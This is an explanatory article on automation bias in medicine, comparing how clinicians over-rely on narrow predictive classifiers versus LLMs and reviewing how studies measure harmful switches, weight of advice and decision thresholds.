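# Automation bias among clinicians using generative and narrow predictive AI

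## Automation bias and the two kinds of medical AI

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's advice instead of checking for oneself, so the user repeats the system's errors. Psychologists studying airline cockpits named it in the 1990s. Medical researchers later applied the term to clinicians who follow a computer's wrong suggestion about a drug, scan or diagnosis.

Clinicians now receive automated suggestions from two kinds of software. A narrow predictive model does one task, such as estimating from a scan how likely a lump is to be cancer, and returns a label, a probability, a score or a marked region. A generative model produces new text or images. In medicine it is usually a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and it can write out a diagnosis with reasons or draft a whole report. Clinicians may defer more readily to fluent text than to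 a bare number, but there are also reasons to expect the reverse, and few experiments have compared the two directly.

### From cockpits to clinics

The aviation industry automated flight tasks largely to reduce human error. Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and Kathleen Mosier, who worked with NASA's Ames Research Center, suspected that automation also caused new errors. In *Automation bias*, they and their colleagues had pilots of computerised aircraft fly test scenarios, and traced the errors to the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The pilots took a mental shortcut, relying on the machine's cue instead of searching for information themselves.

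*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on this work, divides the resulting errors into two kinds. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the aid failed to detect it. They make a commission error when they follow the aid's directive without verifying it, or despite contrary evidence in front of them. In one of her experiments, eighty students tracked a target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated monitor that announced events and told them what to do. These students knew the monitor could fail and the gauges were always right. The monitor gave no prompt for six of the 100 events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students who had worked without it from the start. On six other occasions, the monitor gave an order that contradicted the instruments, and the students obeyed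 an average of 3.92 of these orders.

Students in a simulator differ greatly from doctors treating patients, but two of the experiment's findings are relevant to almost every later discussion. The students with the monitor did better overall (about 89 correct responses out of 100, against 84), so automation bias can occur even when a tool improves overall performance. They also underestimated the monitor's reliability, putting it at roughly 81% when it was 94%, which suggests that people can rely too much on a machine without overrating it.

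Skitka also asked how commission errors happen. The person may never look for other information, or may look, see that it contradicts the machine, and give the machine's version more weight. Making the other information easier to find helps only in the first case.

Medical researchers observed automation bias before they called it that. *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, Goddard's 2012 thesis, recounts a 1999 study of two diagnostic programs in which clinicians gained a correct diagnosis in 12% of cases and dropped one for the computer's wrong answer in 6%. In *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) systematically reviewed the effect across several fields, with particular attention to healthcare. They criticized research on clinical decision support (software that advises health professionals on diagnosis or treatment) for mostly reporting better performance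 and often overlooking the new errors that the software introduced. The review appeared some eleven years before ChatGPT, so its findings can apply to LLMs only by analogy.

### The errors and their neighbours

An invented patient helps distinguish the terms. Mrs Lind is 61 and used to smoke. A CT scan for a persistent cough shows a solid 14 mm nodule in her right lung. A scan from another hospital three years ago shows the same nodule at the same size, which makes cancer much less likely. The last few slices of the new scan also show a small lesion in her liver. A classifier for lung nodules gives "malignancy risk 82%".

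If her radiologist recommends a needle biopsy because of that number and never asks about older scans, he makes a commission error. If he passes over the liver because the software marked nothing there, he makes an omission error, even though its designers never meant it to examine livers. Clinicians interviewed for Health Education England's *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in artificial intelligence (AI)-assisted clinical reasoning*, a guide for NHS staff, feared this habit of reading a missing flag as a sign of low risk. Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, likewise report that clinicians seem most likely to follow automated advice when the result is "normal".

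Over-reliance means following AI advice when the advice is wrong, and researchers can count how often it happens. Automation bias explains only some of these cases. For example, a radiologist who checks everything, finds the case hard and ends up agreeing with a wrong score has over-relied on the AI without skipping any check.

Complacency is a failure to monitor. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of research on both, reports that it occurs when several tasks compete for a person's attention, and that it affects experts as well as novices. Challen and colleagues add that it also occurs at the end of a shift and when a system has generally been reliable. In *Automation complacency*, Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) treat the bias as a mental tendency and complacency as conduct, in which the operator wrongly assumes that all is running smoothly. On that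 account, a hospital can reduce complacency through workload or accountability without removing the bias. The distinction is blurred in practice, and Goddard found writers using "complacency", "over-reliance" and even "confirmation bias" for the same thing.

Anchoring means adjusting too little from a value or diagnosis seen first, and it can happen without a machine. A referral letter containing "probable cancer" can anchor a radiologist just as well as a classifier can. Suppose he would have put Mrs Lind's risk at 20% unaided but settles on 55% after seeing the machine's 82%. The machine's answer has moved his estimate a long way, even though he has not adopted it.

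"Interpretive bias" has no settled meaning in this literature. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, a 2026 article on reading breast images with AI, discusses bias broadly, listing familiar examples such as overestimating a cancer risk after a run of memorable cases, and presents AI partly as a way to correct them. Here the term means more narrowly that a clinician's reading of ambiguous evidence shifts towards the AI's output, even if the clinician doesn't copy that output. For example, after seeing the AI's 82%, the radiologist might describe the nodule's slightly irregular edge as "spiculated", a word for the spiky outline that suggests cancer. Unlike anchoring, which affects his final estimate, interpretive bias affects what he thinks the image shows.

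Under-reliance, the opposite of automation bias, means rejecting or ignoring correct advice. Health Education England's guide distinguishes general scepticism towards AI (aversion bias), dismissal of advice that contradicts one's intuition (rejection bias), and alert fatigue, in which too many false alarms lead staff to ignore the true ones. Radiologists' societies use the term "algorithmic aversion" in their joint statement *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*. A clinician who ignored every output would never over-rely on AI, so a low rate of over-reliance means little without the rate of under-reliance.

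### What each kind of model takes in and returns

The classifier in Mrs Lind's case learned from many scans with known outcomes. It accepts only a CT scan as input and returns a number between 0 and 100%. It cannot answer a different question, and it always returns the same number for the same scan. Its errors can be hard to spot. Challen and colleagues describe a normally reliable model that is given an image unlike those in its training data and still returns a confident estimate of low cancer risk, which a busy clinician accepts.

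An LLM accepts a prompt, which may be a typed question, pasted records or, in many current systems, an image, and returns text on whatever the prompt concerns. In *Black Box Warning*, written for infectious-disease doctors, Schwartz, Link and colleagues (2023) explain that the model learns patterns from enormous quantities of writing and produces the words most likely to follow. Developers often train it further on human ratings of its answers, and because raters like confidence, this can make the model sound confident where a doctor would want doubt. The same prompt can produce different answers. The characteristic error is the confabulation, a fluent but false statement.

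A laboratory analyser gives the doctor a measurement to interpret. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) observes that AI systems supply the interpretation itself. This applies to both the predicted 82% and a page of generated prose. According to AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, the doctor's job therefore changes from making decisions to reviewing the machine's. The difficulty of that review depends on what the system produces.

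A radiologist who sees only "malignancy risk 82%" can look at the nodule again in a minute or so, but he cannot check the number part by part, because it contains no separate claim that he could find to be false. He can check it thoroughly only by making the whole judgement again. If the model is well calibrated, about 82 of every 100 nodules with that score turn out to be malignant. To know whether this holds for patients like Mrs Lind, he would need validation data that do not appear on his screen. *Is a score enough?*, a paper on AI severity scores in radiology, argues that a score has no inherent interpretation, except perhaps at the extremes, and that two radiologists may act differently on the same one.

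Now suppose that he types a summary of the case into an LLM. It returns a paragraph saying that the nodule is new, measures 14 mm and has an irregular edge, that the patient smoked, that these features together favour cancer, and that she should have a biopsy. He can check these claims separately. Measuring the nodule takes seconds. Finding out that it is not new may take a telephone call to the other hospital and half an hour's wait, yet the recommendation depends on the claim that it is new. A hurried reader will probably check only the claims that are quick to verify, and finding them correct may make him more likely to trust the one he has not checked. The paragraph also does not record how the model arrived at its recommendation. Schwartz and colleagues point out that networks with billions of parameters cannot be meaningfully explained in terms that people can follow.

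Their own example illustrates the difficulty. They asked GPT-3.5, now a very old model, for a plan to treat cryptococcal meningitis, a fungal infection of the brain's lining, in a patient with HIV. The plan was orderly and detailed, but two of its recommendations could have seriously harmed the patient. One was to start HIV drugs within two weeks, which a randomised trial had linked to more deaths than a later start. A non-specialist might well miss these errors, which a specialist would notice. They also tried the easiest check available, which was to have the newer GPT-4 review the plan, and GPT-4 approved it.

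A drafting tool goes further and writes Mrs Lind's whole radiology report, with findings, comparison, conclusion and recommendation, ready for signature. The radiologist can check every sentence, including the routine negatives ("no enlarged lymph nodes"), but checking them all amounts to reading the scan afresh. The liver lesion is even harder to catch because the draft does not mention it, which leaves no sentence to check. He will find it only if he looks at the images as though he had no draft, and saving him that work was the reason to buy the tool. AHRQ makes the same point about AI tools in general, saying that clinicians may review less carefully to get the promised reduction in workload.

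Janhonen and colleagues distinguish software that supports a decision from software that makes one, and the distinction applies to all three outputs. If no clinician could assess what went into a recommendation within a reasonable clinical time, the software is making the decision, even if the vendor calls it decision support.

### Model type and output form

The contrast so far has been between a classifier that returns a number and an LLM that returns prose. These pairings are common but nothing makes them necessary. Output form, meaning what the clinician actually sees, can vary while the model stays the same:

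| | The clinician sees a bare number | The clinician sees written text |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow predictive model** | The nodule classifier returns "82%" | The classifier's 82% goes to an LLM, which writes a paragraph around it |
| **Generative model** | An LLM, told to answer with a percentage only, returns "82%" | An LLM returns a paragraph with reasons and a recommendation |

Mrs Lind's radiologist would see "82%" in both cells of the left-hand column and find the number equally hard to scrutinize in each. He would read a paragraph in both cells of the right-hand column, but the reasons in the upper cell would come from a system that did not help produce the score.

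It is difficult to show that clinicians defer more to generative AI by comparing separate experiments. If one experiment finds heavy over-reliance on an LLM's written advice and another finds less on a classifier's score, the difference might come from the written format. It might equally come from the kinds of mistake each model makes, what the clinicians had heard about the model, or a difference between the tasks. An experimenter must keep the advice constant and change only its presentation to isolate the effect of format, and keep the wording constant and change what clinicians believe about its source to isolate the effect of the model's reputation.

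Such experiments could plausibly find more automation bias with either kind of AI. Fluent text may persuade clinicians more than a number does, because it resembles a colleague's opinion, supplies reasons they might not have thought of and sounds just as confident when it is wrong. Schwartz and colleagues expected clinicians to challenge it least when it matched what they wanted to hear. But text also makes specific claims that clinicians can check. An old scan can refute the statement "The nodule is new", whereas a classifier's output of 82% does not show that the classifier never received the old scan.

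## How clinical studies measure over-reliance

To say that a clinician over-relied on an AI, a researcher needs to know that the advice was wrong and what the clinician would have decided without it. Hospital records seldom contain that unaided decision. If a radiologist orders a biopsy after seeing a classifier's score of 82%, the patient's file shows that the radiologist agreed with the classifier, but not whether the radiologist would have ordered the biopsy anyway. Researchers have several ways to establish the unaided decision, and the same behaviour can look rare or common depending on the method.

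### Answering first and revising afterwards

In the most common design, participants study a case, give an initial answer, see the AI's advice and then give a final answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of how people rely on AI and found this sequence in 20 of them. Four studies showed the advice from the start. The counts overlap because some studies combined several experiments. Researchers have developed most of these methods with novices, who took part in 20 of the 22 studies.

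Many of these studies use a framework from Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. They define reliance as a behavior, unlike trust, which is an attitude. A doctor can distrust a system and still follow it because she has no better guide. Earlier researchers often reported how frequently people followed right advice and rejected wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues objected that these figures do not distinguish someone who abandoned a right answer because of the AI from someone who would have been wrong anyway.

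Recording a clinician's answer before she sees the AI's lets researchers check whether she changed it afterwards. If the two answers agree from the outset and she keeps hers, researchers can't tell whether she relied on the AI or on herself. Schemmer and colleagues therefore exclude these cases and calculate two rates from the disagreements. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which the clinician adopted the AI's answer, out of those where she was first wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share in which she kept her own answer, out of those where she was first right and the AI was wrong. Ideally, both would be 100%. A clinician who always adopted the AI's answer would score 100% on RAIR and 0% on RSR, and one who always kept her own would score the reverse.

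### One set of decisions, several rates

Suppose a radiologist decides whether to biopsy lung nodules in 100 patients, and follow-up later shows the right decision for each patient. His initial decision is right in 70 cases, and the AI is right in 80. When they agree, he never changes his decision.

| Radiologist's first answer | AI's advice | Decisions | Right at the end | Wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
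| Right | Right | 58 | 58 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 22 | 14 | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| **Total** | | **100** | **80** | **20** |

His accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, a net gain of ten made up of 14 corrections and 4 losses. Had he copied the AI every time, he would also have finished at 80%, but with 22 corrections and 12 losses. Had he taken the right side in every disagreement, he would have reached 92%. The final accuracy alone cannot distinguish the radiologist who weighs the advice from the one who copies it. The following measures can, to varying degrees:

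| Measure | How to calculate it | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | Right AI answers adopted ÷ cases where only the AI was right | 14/22 = 64% |
| RSR | Right first answers kept ÷ cases where only the clinician was right | 8/12 = 67% |
| Harmful-switch rate, all decisions | Right first answers lost to wrong advice ÷ all decisions | 4/100 = 4% |
| Harmful-switch rate, decisions at risk | Right first answers lost to wrong advice ÷ cases where only the clinician was right | 4/12 = 33% |
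| Over-reliance without a first answer | Wrong advice followed ÷ all wrong advice | 12/20 = 60% |
| Switch fraction | Changes to the AI's answer ÷ all initial disagreements | 18/34 = 53% |

This radiologist's rate of over-reliance on AI can accurately be reported as 4%, 33% or 60%. The 4% estimates how often a patient gets a wrong decision that the radiologist would have got right alone. This figure depends heavily on how good the AI is. If the vendor halved the number of cases in which only the radiologist was right, and he behaved as before, it would fall to 2%. The 33% would not change, because it covers only his behaviour in cases where he is right and the AI is wrong. It always equals 100% minus RSR. The 60% includes eight decisions that he would have got wrong without any AI.

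The switch fraction, one of several measures defined in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), is the share of initial disagreements with the AI in which a person changes their answer to match it. It counts good and bad switches alike. If a clinician corrects 14 wrong answers by switching and abandons 4 right ones, all 18 switches raise the fraction equally. A high value might therefore mean that the clinician accepts the AI's advice too readily or that the AI is usually right when they disagree.

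Rates for decisions at risk are imprecise because few decisions qualify. Even if the radiologist's 12 decisions were independent of one another, the 95% confidence interval around his RSR would run from about 35% to 90%. These rates also depend on which cases the AI gets wrong, because clinicians can defend a correct decision more easily against a blatant mistake than against an error on a subtle case. The RSRs from two studies are therefore comparable only if the AI's errors were equally difficult to spot.

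A careful clinician can also have a low RSR. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which a person could learn to recognise, from random ones, which have no visible pattern. If all of an AI's errors were random and it was more accurate than the clinician overall, she would do best to follow it every time, which would make her RSR zero.

Reporting both rates is still much better than reporting one average. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) did so for dermatology questions, where a single gain in accuracy combined 110 corrected answers with 23 overturned ones. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared advice with and without written explanations. The explanations raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the advice was laid out. But participants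 overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without them, a difference that chance could easily produce. A reader who saw only the overall improvement might conclude that explanations had helped people catch errors.

### What the first answer changes

Asking for a first answer also changes the behaviour that researchers want to observe. Radiologists who must commit to an answer before seeing the AI's output have to examine the images first, whereas in practice the AI's score may already be on screen when they open the scan. Researchers using this design can therefore detect when radiologists abandon a sound judgement, but will largely miss when they fail to form one.

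Recording clinicians' answers before showing them the AI's advice could bias the results in either direction. Clinicians who have already examined the scan properly may be harder to mislead than they would be in ordinary practice. They may also cling to their first answer to avoid seeming inconsistent, which would lower RAIR. Experimenters can test for these effects by randomly assigning some participants to see the advice from the start, but they then have no record of those participants' first answers.

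First answers on later cases may not be unaided either. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked 46 lay participants to distinguish colds, influenza and dengue fever before and after seeing an AI's advice. They noticed that repeated use of the AI could influence participants' answers on a new case before they saw its advice. If earlier advice has led a clinician to suspect dengue too often, she may wrongly diagnose it in a new case before the AI makes the same mistake. RSR will then leave out that error, since it counts only cases in which her first answer was right.

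### Wrong advice, right advice and no advice

Researchers can measure over-reliance without asking clinicians for an answer before they see the AI's advice. They randomly assign clinicians to two groups, one that receives only correct recommendations and one that receives some with deliberate errors. *Trust or Verify* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) used this design with ChatGPT-4o. With enough participants, random assignment makes the groups similar in skill and in attitude to AI. Clinicians can also see the advice from the start, as they would in a clinic. Because researchers choose the errors, they can include a dangerous one that might take years to occur naturally.

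A trial that compares only doctors given right AI advice with doctors given wrong advice cannot show how much harm the wrong advice did, because the difference between the groups also includes the benefit of right advice. Suppose doctors without AI would diagnose 70% of cases correctly. If they score 85% with right advice and 60% with wrong advice, the gap is 25 points, because right advice raised their score by 15 points and wrong advice lowered it by 10. If they score 95% with right advice and 70% with wrong advice, the gap is the same, but wrong advice did no net harm.

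To test whether incorrect AI advice makes clinicians perform worse than they would alone, a study can include a group without AI or have the same participants work through some cases unaided. Studies of computer-aided detection (CAD), software that prompts readers to check suspicious areas on medical images, have done this. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, participants distinguished cancer from its absence best with correct prompts, less well with no prompts and worst with incorrect ones. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* likewise reports more false alarms with incorrect prompts than with none.

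Comparing a group's scores with an unaided baseline shows only the average effect of the AI. If the group scores 70% both with and without AI, clinicians may have ignored it, or it may have corrected 15 answers in every 100 and spoiled another 15. Only paired answers from the same person on the same case can distinguish these possibilities. But a clinician who repeats a case after an hour may remember it, and after a month their answer may change for reasons unrelated to the AI.

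### Advice in the form of a number

Mrs Lind's radiologist moved from 20% to 55% after seeing the classifier's 82%. Unless somebody specifies the risk at which a biopsy becomes justified, nobody can say whether he switched from right to wrong. Researchers who study anchoring use a continuous measure for such cases, the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

For him it is (55 − 20) / (82 − 20), or 0.56, so he moved a little over halfway to the machine's number. A value of 0 means that a person did not change their estimate, and 1 means that they fully adopted the advice.

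The formula is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because the denominator is zero, and it becomes erratic when the two are close. A doctor who starts at 20%, sees advice of 21% and settles on 23% has a weight of advice of 3. A doctor who moves away from the advice has a negative weight. Researchers often clip values to between 0 and 1, which hides both overshooting and movement away from the advice. An alternative formula divides the distance moved by the sum of that distance and the distance remaining to the advice. The result always falls between 0 and 1, but it no longer shows direction. If the radiologist had dropped from 20% to 10% after seeing the advice of 82%, the original formula would give −0.16 and the alternative 0.12, as though he had moved slightly towards the advice.

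Giving advice a large weight is not in itself a bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) summarises research according to which moving about halfway toward the advice is generally reasonable when the adviser is well-intentioned and independent, while people typically move only about 30% of the way. General practitioners who received AI estimates of cancer risk moved about 54% of the way. To call such movement excessive, a researcher has to show that people also move when the advice is worse than their own estimate.

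### Pathologists and tumour cell percentages

Rosbach and colleagues tried to measure harmful switches and anchoring in the same experiment. Their participants were 28 pathology professionals, 25 of them qualified pathologists and more than half with over 15 years' experience. They estimated what percentage of the cells in a patch of stained tissue were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure before they test a tumour's DNA, because a sample with too few tumour cells can give a false negative. Pathologists are known to disagree widely in their estimates.

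Each participant made estimates for 20 images alone. After a break of at least two weeks, meant to let them forget the images, they made estimates for the same 20 with an AI's prediction on screen. The screen also showed the AI's cell markings and some example images as an explanation. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was a real narrow model that counted tumour cells and other cells. About half of its predictions were highly accurate and the rest contained substantial errors, largely because the images came from three collections and the researchers had trained the model on only one of them.

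The task had 101 possible answers, so to count harmful switches, Rosbach and colleagues treated an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value. They chose 25% because it is the minimum for direct DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 AI-aided estimates, the participant switched to the AI's side of 25%. Twenty-nine of these switches corrected a mistake, and 38 replaced a correct classification with the AI's incorrect one. The researchers report the 38 harmful switches, out of 560 estimates, as an automation bias rate of about 7%.

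Rosbach and colleagues divide by all AI-aided estimates, including those in which the AI was right or the pathologist was already wrong. Their 7% is therefore comparable to the 4% in the radiologist's example, not to his 33%. If the pathologists had been right and the AI wrong in, say, 140 of the 560 estimates, the same 38 switches would be 27% of the estimates in which the AI could have misled them. Rosbach and colleagues point out that 7% is within the 6% to 11% range that Goddard and colleagues found in other specialties. That agreement is weaker evidence of a stable human tendency than it appears, because a rate calculated over all decisions also depends on how often the AI is wrong.

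The 25% line also ignores the size of an error. If the true value is 30%, a pathologist who moves from 26% to 24% after seeing a low prediction has made a harmful switch, but one who drops from 90% to 40% when the true value is 90% has not. This helps explain why losses could outnumber gains among the 67 crossings even though the AI improved the estimates on average. The mean distance from the true value fell from 13.6 percentage points unaided to 11.7 with the AI without time pressure, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with the countdown.

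For anchoring, the researchers modelled each final estimate as a weighted average of the pathologist's own earlier estimate and the AI's prediction. This follows from rearranging the weight-of-advice formula:

Final = (1 − w) × initial + w × advice

Here w is the weight of advice. A regression estimated the two weights separately, allowing for some participants generally estimating higher than others. The weights were 0.55 for the pathologist's own estimate and 0.44 for the AI's prediction. When two images had received the same unaided estimate but the AI's predictions for them differed by ten points, the final estimates differed by about 4.4 points. The AI still influenced the final estimate, though less strongly, when its prediction was further from the truth than the pathologist's first estimate. This is the experiment's best evidence that the influence was partly undue.

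The number of harmful switches was the same with and without the countdown, at 19 of 280. However, the errors in those cases were larger with the countdown, averaging 27.8 points from the true value compared with 19.4 without it. The AI's weight in the regression also rose from 0.41 to 0.48. Pathologists under time pressure may therefore rely more on the AI without crossing a clinical threshold more often, although 19 switches in each condition are too few to rule out a difference in frequency. Rosbach and colleagues also acknowledge that a countdown on each image is unlike a long list of waiting specimens.

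Participants with more experience relied on the AI less, as did those who had been more confident in their unaided estimates. Those who were more confident while using the AI relied on it more. The measure of reliance in this analysis counted movement towards both good and bad predictions, so the results do not show that experienced pathologists were better at telling them apart.

Nobody repeated the task without AI, which affects both main findings. Pathologists often give different answers when they estimate the same image twice, so some of the 38 harmful switches may be ordinary variation that happened to cross the cutoff in the AI's direction. The regression has a similar problem, because a pathologist's second estimate and the AI's prediction both track the true percentage. Second estimates made without AI would probably still have appeared to move somewhat towards its predictions. The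 experiment shows that experts made errors in agreement with a faulty model, but 7% and 0.44 probably overestimate the model's effect.

### Sensitivity and the decision threshold

Many clinical decisions are yes-or-no, such as whether to recall a woman after a mammogram, and a wrong yes is a different kind of error from a wrong no. Signal detection theory describes such decisions with two separate quantities. Sensitivity is a person's ability to tell patients with a disease from patients without it, and the threshold, or criterion, is the amount of evidence she requires before she acts. *Referral Decision Making of General Practitioners* applies the theory to GPs who refer patients for suspected cancer. Each patient gives the GP some impression of how much a referral is needed. This impression is stronger on average for patients with cancer, but the two groups overlap. A GP who raises her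 threshold therefore makes fewer needless referrals but misses more cancers, and lowering it has the opposite effect.

The calculation requires two proportions. The hit rate (H) is the share of patients with the disease whom the doctor identifies, and the false alarm rate (F) is the share of patients without the disease whom she flags as having it.

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.8) is 0.84. A larger d′ means better discrimination, and a lower c means the doctor acts on less evidence.

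Suppose a radiologist reads 100 scans with cancer and 100 without. Alone, she flags 80 of the cancers and 20 of the healthy scans, giving a d′ of 1.68 and a c of 0. With an AI, she flags 90 cancers and 34 healthy scans. Her d′ is almost unchanged at 1.69 and her accuracy falls only slightly, from 80% to 78%, but her c drops to −0.43. The AI has made her more willing to flag scans without improving her ability to tell cancerous scans from healthy ones. Whether that is harmful depends on the relative harm of a missed cancer and an unnecessary recall.

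Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found such a shift in threshold among 290 lay participants who judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some received recommendations from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy did not differ detectably between the groups, but people who saw a recommendation had a threshold 0.19 lower than people without AI, and for those who also saw an explanation, it was 0.34 lower. Participants who could explore the evidence but received no recommendation had roughly the same threshold as people without AI. The task was very different from radiology, but the experiment shows that researchers who check only accuracy can miss a change in how people decide.

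Researchers cannot fully identify what has changed using the theory alone. If an AI makes every nodule look slightly more suspicious to a radiologist (interpretive bias), the result is mathematically the same as if she saw the nodules as before but needed less evidence to act. To tell these apart, researchers would need to ask her to describe each nodule, ideally before she decides what to do about it.

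### Drafts and free text

For drafting tools, researchers instead put errors into an AI-written note or report, ask clinicians to edit and sign it, and count the errors that remain. The result also depends on whether the study reports the share of errors left in or the share of documents that still contain one. If a doctor edits 20 drafts with three errors each and removes 48 of the 60 errors, she has left in 20% of them. But if the remaining 12 are in 12 different drafts, 60% of her signed documents still contain an error.

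An error left in a signed report was not always caused by the AI draft. If the draft wrongly calls a nodule new and the radiologist signs it, the draft is almost certainly responsible, since he would hardly have invented that claim. But if the draft omits a liver lesion and he signs it, he might have missed the lesion without a draft too, so measuring omission errors requires a comparison group that writes reports from scratch. Counting uncorrected errors also does not distinguish those the radiologist never read from those he read and thought too trivial to change. Researchers can separate these cases by interviewing participants or tracking their eyes, and by grading each error for possible harm. They should also count correct statements that clinicians delete or alter, because a clinician who rewrites everything will leave few of the AI's errors but may add several of her own.

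Free-text advice is harder to score than a classifier's answer, which is right or wrong once somebody has chosen a cut-off. An LLM might name the correct disease, support it with one false finding and recommend a test that the patient does not need. If a doctor accepts the diagnosis but rejects the test, there is no obvious way to count her response in either RAIR or RSR. Some researchers avoid the problem by using multiple-choice questions, which keep the rates easy to calculate but leave out much of what clinicians use an LLM for.

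Other studies let doctors write their answers and score them against a rubric, a list of points fixed in advance. Doctors might earn credit for the leading diagnosis, plausible alternatives, the findings that support or contradict each one, and the next steps. In Qazi and colleagues' trial, the leading diagnosis earned 18, 9 or 0 points and the score was converted to a percentage, according to MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*. Without a rubric, graders might reward different things, and a polished answer could score well because of its prose.

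Graders also need to be blind to whether a doctor received correct or faulty advice, as they were in that trial. A grader who knows that an answer came after faulty advice may look harder for mistakes. Removing names and group labels does not guarantee blindness, because graders can recognize the style of a paragraph pasted from an LLM. Having two people grade each answer separately at least shows how much the score depends on the grader.

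A difference in average rubric scores does not show how many doctors made harmful switches. If wrong advice lowers the average by ten points, one doctor in ten may have lost every point, or all of them may have lost a few points for weaker reasoning. The rubric can also hide over-reliance, because a doctor who copies an LLM's wrong diagnosis can still earn points by copying its long list of alternatives. A ten-point drop is therefore not comparable to a 10% harmful-switch rate from a classifier study, although both are percentages and both are called "automation bias".

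### How often, in what order and by whose choice

How often the AI is wrong in an experiment affects how people treat its advice. In *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search*, participants searched for cancers with a CAD system that was right 33%, 67% or 83% of the time. They were better at telling whether a cancer was present when the system was more accurate, but only the 83% version improved on having no CAD. More accurate systems also made them more willing to report a cancer. People who see frequent mistakes learn to discount the advice, so an experiment with many seeded errors may underestimate how readily clinicians accept a rare error.

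Researchers include many AI errors in their experiments because realistic error rates would require very large samples. If an AI is wrong in 5% of cases and clinicians would have been right alone in 60% of those, the AI could turn a right answer into a wrong one in only three of every 100 decisions. Collecting 50 such decisions would take nearly 1,700 decisions in total, about three times the 560 that Rosbach and colleagues had.

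Both the type and the frequency of an AI's errors affect how people rely on it. Von Felten and colleagues compared an AI trained on balanced data with one trained on too many dengue cases, and found that the skewed model made participants worse at judging when to rely on it.

The order of correct and incorrect advice also affects over-reliance. Von Felten and colleagues cite earlier work in which good first impressions of an AI increased over-reliance. Over-reliance will therefore tend to be higher in an experiment that opens with a run of correct advice than in one with an error in the second case, even if both contain the same number of errors. In Benk and Miller's experiment, participants who saw recommendations, with or without explanations, lowered their thresholds further between the training round and the test, while those without recommendations did not. An opening run of correct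 advice may be realistic, since hospitals are unlikely to keep a tool that fails in its first week. But researchers who compare two kinds of AI need to give both the same opening or randomise the order for each participant.

Finally, clinicians may be free to leave the advice unread. A classifier's score usually appears on the screen automatically, whereas a doctor often has to open a chatbot and type a question. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, which reports Qazi and colleagues' trial, describes LLM use as voluntary. If half of a group never consults a faulty LLM, and the fault lowers each of the others' scores by 20 points, the group's average falls by only ten. A hospital deciding whether to make the tool available needs that average, but it understates the effect on those who read the advice. Analysing only the doctors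 who consulted the LLM does not solve the problem, because they may be less confident than the rest or may have used it for the hardest cases. A chatbot could therefore appear safer than a classifier because fewer clinicians read its output.

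## Reliance on classifiers and risk scores

Clinicians usually see a classifier's output without requesting it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studied a classifier used at a large US academic health system to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot blocking an artery in the lungs, on CT scans. When it detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and displays a bright orange alert, with a heat map over the suspicious region. Otherwise, the scan keeps its place and gets a grey indicator.

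### What an alert changes

Radiologists in this health system diagnose a clot on about 10% of these scans. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite pooled estimates that classifiers for this task flag 88% of scans with a clot and clear 86% of scans without one. At those rates, a flag would raise the chance of a clot from 10% to about 41%, and a grey indicator would lower it to about 1.5%. Some deference to the output is therefore reasonable. Deference becomes a bias if the radiologist treats a 41% chance as near-certainty and stops checking.

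A classifier's heat map marks areas of a scan for the radiologist to examine. A correct mark spares her a long search through hundreds of cross-sectional images, while a wrong one makes her examine a harmless shadow that she might otherwise have passed over. In either case, she may look less carefully at the unmarked images.

An alert can lower a radiologist's threshold for diagnosing a clot, because if she dismisses the alert and the patient later proves to have had a clot, the records will show that the software flagged it and she did not. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues list liability among the pressures that may lead radiologists to agree with the AI.

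### Planted errors

Two experiments from 2023 shaped the current view that wrong labels mislead clinicians. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The most experienced group of radiologists averaged over 15 years' experience, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the radiological society whose journal published the experiment.

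| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

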